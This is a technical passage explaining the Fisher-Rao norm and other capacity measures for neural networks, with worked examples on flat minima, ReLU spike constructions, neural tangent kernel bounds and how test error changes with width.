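Liang and colleagues prove the identity layer by layer, but the routes of the previous section give a shorter argument. For a given input, call a route active if every hidden unit on it has a positive output. The network's output is the sum, over the active routes, of the route's product times the input at its start. A small change in the weights normally leaves the same routes active. Each product is proportional to each of its own weights, so multiplying a weight by the derivative of the product with respect to that weight gives back the product. A route has L+1 weights, so we count its product L+1 times when we add up over all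 weights:

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)=(L+1)\,f(x)$$

With input (0, 1), the small network from the first section has two active routes, whose weight products are 2·3 = 6 and 1·1 = 1, so the output is 7. Each of the two weights on the first route contributes 6 to the left-hand side, and each of the two on the second contributes 1, for a total of 14, twice the output.

The argument holds only if every route through the network has the same number of weights, so it fails for networks with skip connections or with biases in the later layers. Liang and colleagues set all biases to zero and found that this made little difference to accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Huszár (2018), in *My notes on (Liang et al., 2017)*, points out that adding an input fixed at 1 restores the first layer's biases, since the weights on that input act as biases.

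By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ∂ℓ/∂f times the gradient of the output. Substituting the identity gives the formula for a network with one output:

$$\|\theta\|_{\rm fr}^2=(L+1)^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,f(x)\right)^2\right]$$

With several outputs, the product inside becomes a sum over the outputs. The simplest case is the absolute loss |f − y|, whose derivative is +1 or −1. The norm is then L+1 times the root-mean-square output, that is, the square root of the average squared output. If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, the example network outputs 3 and 7, so its Fisher-Rao norm is

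$$2\sqrt{\frac{3^2+7^2}{2}}=2\sqrt{29}\approx 10.8$$

The factor of 2 arises because the norm measures the whole step with the matrix at its end point. If we instead move from zero weights to θ in a straight line and recompute the matrix all the way along, the total length is √29, or about 5.4, which equals the root-mean-square output. It therefore makes sense to divide the norm by L+1 before comparing networks of different depth. Otherwise, adding a hidden layer that only copies the previous one would raise the norm by half, even though the function stays the same.

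The Fisher-Rao norm is not strictly a norm. Doubling θ quadruples the example's outputs and raises the value from 10.8 to 43.1, whereas a norm would only double. The Fisher-Rao norm can also be zero when the weights are not all zero.

### Invariance and flat minima

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, so Liang and colleagues argue that a measure meant to explain test error should too. The Fisher-Rao norm has this property among networks of equal depth. In the previous section's example, adding two cancelling units raised the path-1 norm from 11 to 21. The Fisher-Rao norm stays at 10.8 because the outputs are still 3 and 7. If the added units' outgoing weights were 500 and −500 instead of 5 and −5, the path-1 norm would be 1,011 and the Fisher-Rao norm would still be 10.8.

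The Barron norm is also a property of the function, but it is a minimum over all networks that compute that function, and this minimum is hard to find. The Fisher-Rao norm takes only one forward pass per example because it averages over a sample of data. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) shows that computing any true norm of a ReLU network's function exactly from its weights is NP-hard once the network has enough layers.

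Liang and colleagues also wanted to repair an older idea, that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The usual measures of flatness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and rescaling can change them arbitrarily. In the example, hidden unit 1 outputs 2 for the input (0, 1), so under the squared loss ½(f − y)² the second derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is 2² = 4. Rescaling the unit by 10 makes its output 20 and the second derivative 400, so the minimum looks a hundred times sharper in that direction even though the function is the same.

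The Fisher-Rao norm multiplies curvature by the squared weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling. If rescaling reduces an outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3 and raises the curvature from 4 to 400, the product stays the same, because 3²·4 and 0.3²·400 are both 36. When labels follow the network's own predicted probabilities, the squared norm equals the expected value of θᵀHθ, where H is the Hessian. This is the curvature of the loss along the line that scales all the weights up or down together. A minimum can be flat along that line and steep in every other direction, so a low Fisher-Rao norm is a much weaker property than flatness.

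The evidence for flatness is mixed. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained logistic regression on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay. As weight decay increased from zero, validation accuracy rose from 93.48 to 94.08 per cent and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from 12.3 to 15.8, so the sharper solutions generalised better. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units showed the same pattern. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) accept that networks can generalise at any sharpness, as measured by the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and propose a soft version of the Hessian's rank instead.

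Granziol also doubts that invariance to rescaling matters much in practice, because rescaling distorts the gradient as badly as the Hessian, yet gradient descent works, and nobody rescales a network halfway through training. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a measure only because an artificial rescaling can change it. It doesn't weaken the case for requiring explanations to be invariant, but that requirement is easy to meet, since even the network's output at one arbitrary input is invariant.

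### Below every other norm

Liang and colleagues proved that, under the absolute loss, the Fisher-Rao norm divided by L+1 is never larger than the product of spectral norms, the group norms or the path norms, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. The path-1 bound holds because no output can exceed the path-1 norm times the largest input coordinate, so neither can the root-mean-square output.

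For the two inputs of the example, the data factor is 1 for every measure in the table below except the path-2 norm. The path-2 norm's factor is the square root of the average number of active routes that start at a non-zero input. That average is 1.5 in the original network and 2.5 after we add the two cancelling units.

| Measure, including its data factor | Original network | With the two cancelling units |
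|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao norm ÷ 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | 7.3 | 18.4 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 8.4 | 23.2 |
| Path-2 norm | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| Path-1 norm | 11 | 21 |

Liang and colleagues call the Fisher-Rao norm an "umbrella" for the other measures, but the guarantees for those measures do not carry over to it. It lies below them all, but so does a measure that assigns 0 to every network, which provides no guarantee. Every network with a path-1 norm of at most 10 has a root-mean-square output of at most 10 (for inputs between −1 and 1), but many networks with small outputs have very large path norms. Limiting the Fisher-Rao norm therefore gives a larger class of functions than limiting the path norm, and the larger class has at least as high a Rademacher complexity. A guarantee for the path norm covers only part of this larger class, although a guarantee for the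 Fisher-Rao norm would also apply to the path norm.

### A theorem for linear networks

A direct guarantee does exist for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. Such a network multiplies its weight matrices into a single vector v and outputs v·x. Consider all the networks whose Fisher-Rao norm is at most (L+1)r under the absolute loss, so that their root-mean-square output is at most r. With d inputs and n training examples, Liang and colleagues proved that this class has an expected Rademacher complexity of

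$$R_n\;\le\;r\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Neither width nor depth appears in the bound. It requires only that the matrix E[xxᵀ] has full rank, meaning that no input coordinate is always a linear combination of the others.

The bound follows from changing coordinates so that the inputs have an average square of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. The root-mean-square output is then the ordinary length of v, so v is at most r long. The agreement between the network and the random signs is v·s/n, where s is the sum of the n input vectors, each multiplied by its random sign. Each input has an average squared length of d, and the cross terms average out because the signs are random, so s is about √(nd) long. The largest possible agreement is the product of the two lengths divided by n, which is about r√(d/n).

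For 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.25r, which can be informative when the outputs are not much larger than the margins. But a linear network computes only a linear function, however many layers it has. Linear classifiers with d inputs have VC dimension d, so counting the d coefficients of v would already give a guarantee of order √(d/n). The theorem shows that the Fisher-Rao norm ignores redundant weights, as a good measure should, but it does not cover nonlinear functions, which are the reason for using neural networks.

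### What is missing for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, Liang and colleagues describe a direct bound as challenging and offer a two-part one instead. For the class F of networks whose root-mean-square output is at most 1, and a smaller class G with a limited spectral, group or path norm, they proved

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_n(F)\;\le\;\sup_{f\in F}\,\inf_{g\in G}\,\|f-g\|_\infty\;+\;\frac{\text{logarithmic factors}}{\sqrt n}$$

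The first term is an approximation error. It is the distance from a function f in F to the closest function g in G, for the f where this distance is largest. The distance between two functions is their largest difference at any input. The second term is the known guarantee for G, which shrinks as n grows. With a group or path norm, it also contains a factor of 2^L. The first term does not depend on n, and Liang and colleagues do not evaluate it.

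We can evaluate it for a network with three hidden units. Let the inputs be a number x, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and a constant 1 that supplies the biases. The function

$$f(x)=\frac{t}{s}\Big[\max(0,x-a+s)-2\max(0,x-a)+\max(0,x-a-s)\Big]$$

is a triangular spike of height t centred on a. It falls to zero at a distance s on either side and stays there. Its root-mean-square output is t√(2s/3). However tall we make the spike, we can keep this below 1 by making the spike narrow enough. But functions with a limited path norm have limited outputs, so their distance from the tip of the spike grows with t. The approximation error is therefore infinite, and the proposition gives no guarantee even for this very small network.

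With 300 hidden units, a network can fit random labels of +1 or −1 on 100 training inputs by placing a spike of height 1 and the matching sign on each input. If every spike has s = 10⁻⁶, the network fits all 100 labels with a margin of 1, and its root-mean-square output over fresh inputs is √(2·100·10⁻⁶/3), or about 0.008. Its Fisher-Rao norm is 0.016. Only 0.02 per cent of fresh inputs fall on a spike, and the output is zero everywhere else, so the network has learned nothing it can use on new data.

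The same construction works for any pattern of signs, so the class of networks with a Fisher-Rao norm of at most 0.016 has a Rademacher complexity of at least 1 on these inputs. Making the spikes taller and narrower increases the complexity without limit while the norm stays the same. For linear networks with the same two inputs and the same norm, the theorem gives a complexity of about 0.001. A guarantee for ReLU networks therefore cannot depend on the Fisher-Rao norm alone once the network has about three hidden units for each training example. The path-1 norm does reflect this complexity, reaching about 600 million because the steep sides of the spikes require outgoing weights of a million or more.

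Gradient descent may never produce such a network, but then the guarantee would have to use some property of training as well as the norm. Spikes can also be harmless. *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows that wide networks can interpolate noisy labels without losing accuracy if tiny fluctuations are added to a smooth activation function. The spikes then fit the noise, and the smooth part determines the predictions. A network of that kind, with outputs near ±1, has a Fisher-Rao norm of about 2 and a low test error. The spikes-only network has a far lower norm but is useless for prediction, so the norm ranks the two in the wrong order.

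We can prove a guarantee if we add a limit that excludes tall, narrow spikes. Tu, He and Tao (2020), in *Understanding Generalization in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved one for recurrent ReLU networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. They split the network into two parts, the linear network left after removing the ReLUs and a remainder. They bound the linear part with a version of the Fisher-Rao norm. For the remainder, they need to limit the total absolute weight into any unit, as in the group norm with p = 1 and q = ∞ from the previous section. When the recurrent weights into every unit sum to less than 1, they can bound both parts with the weights alone, and the Fisher-Rao norm only makes the guarantee tighter.

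Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, state upper and lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks without this extra limit, but their proof does not establish them. For the upper bound, they replace the loss on every example with the same constant, which leaves the expected sum of the random signs. They take this expectation to be about √n, but it is exactly zero, because each sign is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The typical absolute size of the sum is of order √n, but using that would not fix the proof, because replacing all the losses with one constant removes the choice of a function to suit the signs. The spike network shows how much that choice can matter.

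### Two versions of the norm

The Fisher-Rao norm has two versions, which differ in where the labels in the average come from. The model version draws them from the network's own predicted probabilities, while the empirical version uses the actual labels. The choice did not matter for the absolute loss used so far, because its derivative is always +1 or −1 and the labels drop out of the formula. With other losses, they do not. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) includes a formula for the empirical version in its list of norm-based measures.

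Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the empirical matrix, despite its name, is not an estimate of the model matrix. The two agree when the model matches the true source of the labels and there is enough data for the model's capacity, which is unlikely for a network large enough to fit anything. The name is also ambiguous, because many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the model matrix whenever the inputs come from a sample.

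For the squared loss, with each label modelled as the network's output plus random noise of variance 1, the model version of the norm is again L+1 times the root-mean-square output. A network that interpolates labels of +1 and −1 outputs exactly those labels on the training inputs, so its norm there is L+1. With one hidden layer this is 2, whatever the width and whether the labels are true or random. The norm therefore cannot account for the much larger generalisation gap that Zhang and colleagues found with random labels.

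This follows directly from the formula, though Liang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) showed that the average Fisher-Rao norm also approaches a value independent of width in very wide networks. This satisfies the requirement of boundedness, as any constant would.

Dividing by the margin doesn't restore the missing information. In a two-class network with one output, the margin is the output times the label, so on correctly classified examples it equals the absolute value of the output. The model norm on the training inputs is therefore L+1 times the root-mean-square margin. Dividing this by a typical margin leaves only the depth and how unequal the margins are.

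Measuring the norm on fresh inputs can distinguish the networks. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* estimates a root-mean-square output from samples outside the training set, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. For the spike network, the model norm is 2 on the training inputs and 0.016 on fresh ones. The difference between the two values is the sign of overfitting here, whereas the low value alone would suggest a simple function.

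The empirical version is even less informative on the training data. Under the squared loss, the derivative is the error f − y, so the norm is zero for every interpolating network. Kunstner and colleagues make the same point about the empirical Fisher matrix, which vanishes as the errors do, while the model matrix approaches the Hessian. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), Liang and colleagues used their identity to prove that if training stops where the gradient is zero and the network classifies every training example correctly, all the margins are at least 1. The loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so the empirical norm is also zero for such a network (counting the slope at exactly 1 as zero).

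Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m, or with its extension to many classes, cross-entropy. If every example has the same margin m, the formula gives

$$\text{empirical: }\;(L+1)\,\frac{|m|}{1+e^{m}}\qquad\qquad\text{model: }\;(L+1)\,\frac{|m|}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}}$$

For one hidden layer the values are:

| Margin on every example | Empirical version | Model version |
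|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.13 |
| −10 | 20 | 0.13 |

Once a network interpolates, longer training increases its margins and drives both versions of the Fisher-Rao norm towards zero on the training data, the empirical one much faster. Granziol derived a corresponding result that, under cross-entropy, the gradient and the Hessian both tend to zero as the loss does. A low Fisher-Rao norm may therefore reflect only long training, and so may a high weight norm.

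The last row of the table matters when the average runs over test examples. Liang and colleagues estimated both versions on a test set in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and the empirical version uses the test labels. An example that the network confidently gets wrong adds a great deal to the empirical norm, while one that it confidently gets right adds almost nothing. Suppose that every test example has a margin of either 10 or −10. The empirical norm is then almost exactly 20 times the square root of the test error, or 7.7 at an error of 15 per cent and 11.0 at 30 per cent. When computed on test data, the empirical norm will tend to follow the generalisation gap of interpolating networks because it already contains the test error. It is therefore not a capacity measure in the sense of a quantity computed from the network and its training data. The model version uses the test inputs but not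 their labels, and in this example it is 0.13 at both error rates.

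## What happens to the measures, and to test error, as width goes to infinity?

Training starts from random weights, which are usually smaller in wider networks. A unit in a square hidden layer of width h adds up h weighted inputs, and the typical size of the sum stays the same at every width only if each weight has a variance proportional to 1/h. For ReLU networks the standard variance is 2 divided by the number of connections into the unit, where the 2 compensates for the ReLU setting negative values to zero. The network's output has no ReLU, so the weights into it have variance 1/h. If the input coordinates have an average square of 1, the average squared output is also 1 at any width and depth. We can calculate each measure for such a network.

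A square hidden layer has h² weights with an average square of 2/h. The squares add up to 2h, so the layer's Frobenius norm is √(2h), which is 14 for h = 100 and 141 for h = 10,000. Its spectral norm approaches 2√2, or about 2.8, as h grows. The Frobenius norm keeps growing because it adds up the squared stretching over all h directions, while the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch.

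A network with d inputs and one output has d·hᴸ routes. The squared product of the weights along a route averages 2ᴸ/(d·hᴸ), so the squares sum to about 2ᴸ over all routes, and the path-2 norm is about 2^(L/2) at every width. The path-1 norm sums the absolute values of the same d·hᴸ products, each of order 1/√(d·hᴸ), so it is of order √(d·hᴸ) and grows as h^(L/2). The Fisher-Rao norm under the absolute loss is L+1 times the root-mean-square output, or about L+1 here.

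The table gives typical values for a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers, along with the width-dependent factor in each measure's guarantee.

| Measure | Growth with h | h = 100 | h = 10,000 | Width factor in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | h^(L/2) | 200 | 20,000 | none |
| Product of spectral norms | h^(1/2) | 8 | 44 | h^((L−1)/2) |
| Path-1 norm | h^(L/2) | 1,000 | 100,000 | none |
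| Path-2 norm | bounded | 2 | 2 | h^(L/2) |
| Fisher-Rao norm | bounded | 3 | 3 | no guarantee for ReLU networks |

The product of spectral norms grows only because of the first layer, which isn't square because it has 100 inputs however many units it feeds. The Frobenius norm of a square layer is at most √h times its spectral norm, and substituting this crude bound into the width-free Frobenius guarantee gives the width factor for the spectral product.

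When h rises from 100 to 10,000, both path-norm bounds become 100 times as large. The path-1 norm itself grows 100-fold, and its bound has no width factor. The path-2 norm stays at 2, but its bound contains a factor of h. Since both bounds shrink as 1/√n, making up for this would take 10,000 times as many training examples.

### The Fisher matrix of a wide random network

The Fisher-Rao norm is the only measure in the table that stays bounded as width grows without a width factor appearing elsewhere, but only because it has no generalisation guarantee in which one could appear. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* explains the norm's behaviour by working out how the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix change with width. The paper uses the squared loss, for which this matrix is the average outer product of the output's gradient with itself, and evaluates the matrix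 at the random initial weights.

The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is a product of two numbers, the output of the unit where the weight starts and the sensitivity of the network's output to the unit where it ends. If we square these derivatives and add them up over a square layer, we get the sum of the squared unit outputs times the sum of the squared sensitivities. The h unit outputs have an average square of 1, so their squares add up to about h. Each sensitivity is of order 1/√h, so their squares add up to a constant. The squared length of the gradient is therefore of order h. (The calculation treats the forward and backward signals as independent although they share weights, an approximation that agreed well with simulations.)

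This squared length, averaged over the inputs, is the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, and it is of order h. With two or more hidden layers, the network has about h² weights and the matrix has as many eigenvalues, so the average eigenvalue is of order h/h² = 1/h. For the network in the table, this average falls from about 0.010 to 0.00015. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, there are about h weights, so the average doesn't fall.

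The largest eigenvalue instead grows in proportion to h. For n training inputs, the Fisher matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a much smaller n × n matrix. Each entry of the smaller matrix is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, divided by n. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even for unrelated inputs these inner products are positive on average and of order h. The smaller matrix therefore has n² entries of order h/n, which give it one eigenvalue of order h with an eigenvector whose entries are nearly equal. In the network of the table, with many uncorrelated inputs, this eigenvalue is about 0.59h, so it rises from 59 at h = 100 to 5,900 at h = 10,000. A small step in the corresponding direction of weight space moves the outputs for all inputs up or down together, while a step in most other directions hardly changes any output.

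For the Fisher-Rao norm, the paper multiplies the average squared weight, which is of order 1/h, by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is of order h, so the width cancels. The resulting constant is too small for ReLU networks without biases, because the proof drops the products of weights from different layers, which don't average out. For the network in the table, the proof gives an average squared norm of 3 and the identity from the previous section gives 9, both independent of h. The identity also shows that the norm is constant because the initialisation was designed to keep the outputs constant.

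The falling average eigenvalue does not by itself explain why wide networks generalise, even though small eigenvalues mean flat directions. The theorem concerns random weights before training, so the eigenvalues are the same for true and random labels. It applies to trained weights only so far as they resemble random ones. There is some evidence that they do early in training, though it concerns the speed of training rather than test error. Gradient descent cannot converge if the learning rate exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue, and during one pass through MNIST the training loss began to diverge at a learning rate close to the threshold calculated from the initial weights.

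### Training with a fixed kernel

A gradient step on one example changes the output at another input in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. This inner product is called the neural tangent kernel. With the standard recipe, and after division by h where necessary, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the network widens, and it changes less during training, so in the limit training acts like regression with a fixed kernel.

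Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied wide networks with one hidden layer of h units, small random incoming weights and fixed output weights of ±1/√h. When h is large enough, training moves each unit's weights by at most a distance of order 1/√h, so the layer as a whole moves a bounded distance. The layer's initial Frobenius norm grows as √h, which eventually makes this movement negligible by comparison. The initial path-1 norm also grows as √h, and training can change it by at most √d times the distance the layer moves, where d is the number of inputs. In a wide enough network of this kind, both norms therefore come almost entirely from the random starting weights, and they would be nearly the same whether the network was trained on true or random labels.

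What does differ is how hard the labels are to fit. For inputs of length 1, the kernel of this network is the matrix H with entries

$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

and Arora and colleagues proved that, with labels of ±1 collected in a vector y, the trained network's test error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithms. To see how the labels enter, take two training inputs with an inner product of 0.9. The diagonal entries of H are 1/2 and the other two are 0.385. If both inputs have the label +1, then yᵀH⁻¹y is 2.26. If one has +1 and the other −1, it is 17.5, because the network must then give opposite answers to two very similar inputs.

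The proof treats the network as a linear function of its weight changes. The smallest change that fits the labels has squared length yᵀH⁻¹y, and gradient descent ends up close to it. The gradient of the output has squared length of about 1/2 at every input, for any h, so the class of networks whose weights lie within distance B of their initial values has Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n). Setting B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) and multiplying by the usual factor of 2 gives the bound.

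For random labels, the average value of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of H. The eigenvalues average 1/2, so this sum is at least 2n. At that value the bound is 2, which is vacuous, as it should be for unpredictable labels. If the labels come from a linear function β·x, the square root of yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 3 times the length of β, however large n is, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n. Arora and colleagues proved similar limits for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

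They then computed the quantity for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. It rose with the share of random labels and closely followed the trend of the test error. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fits the label components with larger eigenvalues faster, which also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

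So this quantity separates true labels from random ones, which the Fisher-Rao norm on the training data and the initial values of the other norms cannot do. However, it is a property of the data and the architecture, and we can compute it without training a network. It has the same value at every width, so it cannot explain why test error falls as networks get wider. It also gives a guarantee only for networks far wider than any in use, since the required width is a high power of n.

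Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks with all layers trained. Their argument bypasses Rademacher complexity. Near its random start, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss is almost convex, and stochastic gradient descent does nearly as well on average as the best fixed set of weights nearby. The algorithm uses every example once. Each example is therefore still fresh when its turn comes, and the network's error on it at that moment is an unbiased estimate of test error. For a network picked at random from those along the way, they proved

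$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\inf_{f}\,\frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{(L+1)R}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start. Here f ranges over the linearised networks whose weights in each layer move by at most R/√h, in a scaling where the output carries an extra factor of √h. A larger R allows a better fit but raises the second term. Choosing R just large enough to fit the labels turns the bound into (L+1)·√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), up to logarithms, where K is the neural tangent kernel of the deep network.

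The width h does not appear in the bound, provided that it is at least of order n⁷. For 10,000 examples, that is 10²⁸ units per layer, before constants. Cao and Gu evaluated √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) for a five-layer network trained to distinguish 3s from 8s in MNIST. It was small with true labels, rose as they flipped more labels, and could exceed 1 when half were flipped. These values omit the depth factor and the constants, so they confirm that the quantity responds to the labels but do not provide a usable guarantee.

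How fast test error falls with more data in this limit depends on how well the architecture suits the task. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2023) calculates the eigenvalues of the kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks. The functions with the largest eigenvalues depend on small patches of neighbouring inputs. If the true function depends on one such patch, the error falls as a power of n whose exponent is set by the effective dimension of the patch. If it depends on all the inputs, the full input dimension sets the exponent, and learning becomes extremely slow. The initial weights have the same distribution in both cases, so norms computed from them can't be used to predict which task is easier.

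### The part of the test error that width removes

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) attribute most of the extra test error of narrower networks, compared with the kernel limit, to chance in the initial weights. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten coordinates each, with 20 random starts at every width. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit the data, then declined slowly as width increased. When they averaged the outputs of the 20 networks at each width, test error beyond the peak was nearly flat.

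Their explanation starts from the initial kernel, which at finite width differs from its limit by a random amount of order 1/√h because it is a sum over h random units. The trained network's outputs vary as a result, so the boundary between the two classes lies a distance of order 1/√h from where the average network would put it. For a nearly optimal boundary, the gains and losses from a small shift cancel to first order, and the remaining change in test error is proportional to the square of the shift. Test error should therefore exceed that of the average network by an amount of order 1/h.

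With N for the number of weights, which grows as h², the curve that Geiger and colleagues fitted to their MNIST results is

$$\text{test error}\;=\;0.054+6.4\,N^{-1/2}-49\,N^{-3/4}$$

With exponents taken from the theory, the formula gives a test error of 6.6 per cent for 100,000 weights and 5.9 per cent for a million, against a limit of 5.4 per cent. Fitting the exponent of the excess over that limit freely gives −0.42 instead of −0.5, and the fit is less certain still if the limit is also unknown. The 1/h law rests on a heuristic argument, and the evidence supports it well but not exactly.

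On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks a little wider than the threshold, with 40 to 64 channels per layer, had an average accuracy of 67 to 72 per cent, and the widest single networks reached about 77.5 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 20 of the narrow networks gave 80.5 to 80.7 per cent. Averaging can therefore provide much of the improvement that extra width does, and here it provided more.

A weight norm of a single network is unlikely to reflect this variation. Two wide networks with independent random initialisations have almost equal Frobenius and path norms, since each norm is a sum over very many weights, yet the networks give different predictions on some inputs. The path norms also fail to track the variation as the width h grows, because the variation shrinks while the path-1 norm rises and the path-2 norm stays the same.

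The Fisher-Rao norm is a more plausible predictor of test error, if we measure it on fresh inputs. Averaged over random starts, the mean squared output equals the mean squared output of the average network plus the variance between networks. For regression with the squared loss, this variance is exactly what the random start adds to the test error. The effect is large near the interpolation threshold, where Geiger and colleagues found that the mean squared output over training and test images rose sharply along with the test error. They argue that a network with barely enough weights must inflate its outputs to reach the required margin on every example. The Fisher-Rao norm under the absolute loss rises and falls with this mean square, so it would have peaked as well.

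Well beyond the threshold, though, we can't tell from one network's mean squared output how much of it is variance. We can estimate the variance by training two networks from independent initialisations and taking half the mean squared difference between their outputs, which requires only unlabelled inputs. This estimate doesn't include the error that the two networks share.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

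The kernel limit results from how the output is scaled. If we divide the output weights of a network with one hidden layer by a further √h, so that they are of order 1/h, the output becomes an average over the hidden units, as in the definition of the Barron norm. The units' random contributions then nearly cancel at the start of training, and each unit has to change substantially for the network to fit the labels. The infinite-width limit with this scaling is called the mean-field limit, and in it training changes the whole distribution of units. The network learns features because the units change what they respond to.

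In a network with one hidden layer, the initial path-1 norm does not grow with width under mean-field scaling. With 100 inputs, it is 9 at both h = 100 and h = 10,000, whereas under the standard recipe it rises from 90 to 900. At these norms, with inputs of ±1 and 50,000 examples, Barron and Klusowski's bound on the Rademacher complexity is 0.15 at every width under mean-field scaling, compared with 15 under the standard recipe at h = 10,000. Training can still raise the norm, but towards a value that depends on the final distribution of units and hence on the labels. The growth in the table therefore comes from the standard initial scale rather than from width itself. In deeper networks, shrinking only the output weights removes one factor of √h, so the norm still grows as h^((L−1)/2).

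Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, moved between the two limits by multiplying the network's output by a factor α and varying α over 11 orders of magnitude. Most of their experiments used networks with three hidden layers and 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothes, divided into two groups. The change between the regimes came at α of order 1/√h, where h is the width. The kernel barely moved during training when α was above this value, but changed by more than its original size when α was below it.

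In both regimes, the variance between random starts fell as 1/h, and the test error of an average over 20 networks was essentially independent of width. Wider networks therefore benefit from reduced variance outside the kernel limit too. But the two regimes approach different final errors, and neither error is always lower. Fully connected networks did better with an almost fixed kernel on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better when it learned features. The boundary between the regimes depends on α√h, so widening a network at fixed α moves it out of the feature-learning regime, which can raise the error of the averaged network.

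Geiger and colleagues also used the kernel from the end of training for ordinary kernel regression, which generalised about as well as the network itself. However, the proofs above don't justify using yᵀK⁻¹y with this final kernel for networks that learn features, because they require a kernel chosen without the labels, and training has already fitted this one to the labels.

For some tasks, the initial kernel predicts a network's test error very poorly. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ where each term builds on the one before. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' test error was orders of magnitude below that of regression with their initial kernel. On CIFAR-10, however, a wide ResNet and its kernel performed similarly up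 to about 10,000 examples.

They then asked whether the amount of feature learning predicts test error. The obvious measure is how far the kernel moves during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. On staircase functions, kernel movement seemed at first to distinguish true labels from shuffled ones, but the difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which left the test error largely unchanged. Measures based on the last hidden layer did no better. In one comparison with 20,000 examples, the test loss was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones, but only the network trained on shuffled labels had the last-layer pattern expected of strong feature learning.

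## Does measuring weights from their starting point stop the growth with width?

In a wide network, most of the Frobenius norm and the path-1 norm comes from the random starting weights. These weights cannot cause overfitting by themselves, because they don't depend on the training data. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) therefore argue against measuring norms from zero, since an untrained network has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n at any width, yet the product of its Frobenius norms grows without limit as the width h increases. They propose measuring the distance from initialisation instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

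Neyshabur and colleagues had seen the reason for this in their 2018 experiments with two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, the Frobenius norm of the trained hidden layer fell at first and then rose, but its distance from initialisation kept falling. A unit's trained incoming weights were almost at right angles to its initial ones in small networks, but pointed in nearly the same direction in the widest ones. In the output layer, the norm and the distance from initialisation were similar and both fell slightly, so the random start mattered little there.

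They therefore describe each hidden unit i by two numbers. Its unit capacity β_i is the distance its incoming weights moved during training, and its unit impact α_i is the length of its vector of outgoing weights:

$$\beta_i=\|u_i-u_i^0\|\qquad\qquad \alpha_i=\|v_i\|$$

Suppose that in the small example network, unit 1's incoming weights went from (1, 1) to (1, 2) during training, and unit 2's went from (−1, 0.5) to (−1, 1). The unit capacities are then 1 and 0.5, and the unit impacts are 3 and 1. The sum of α_iβ_i is 3.5, compared with 8.12 when the weights are measured from zero.

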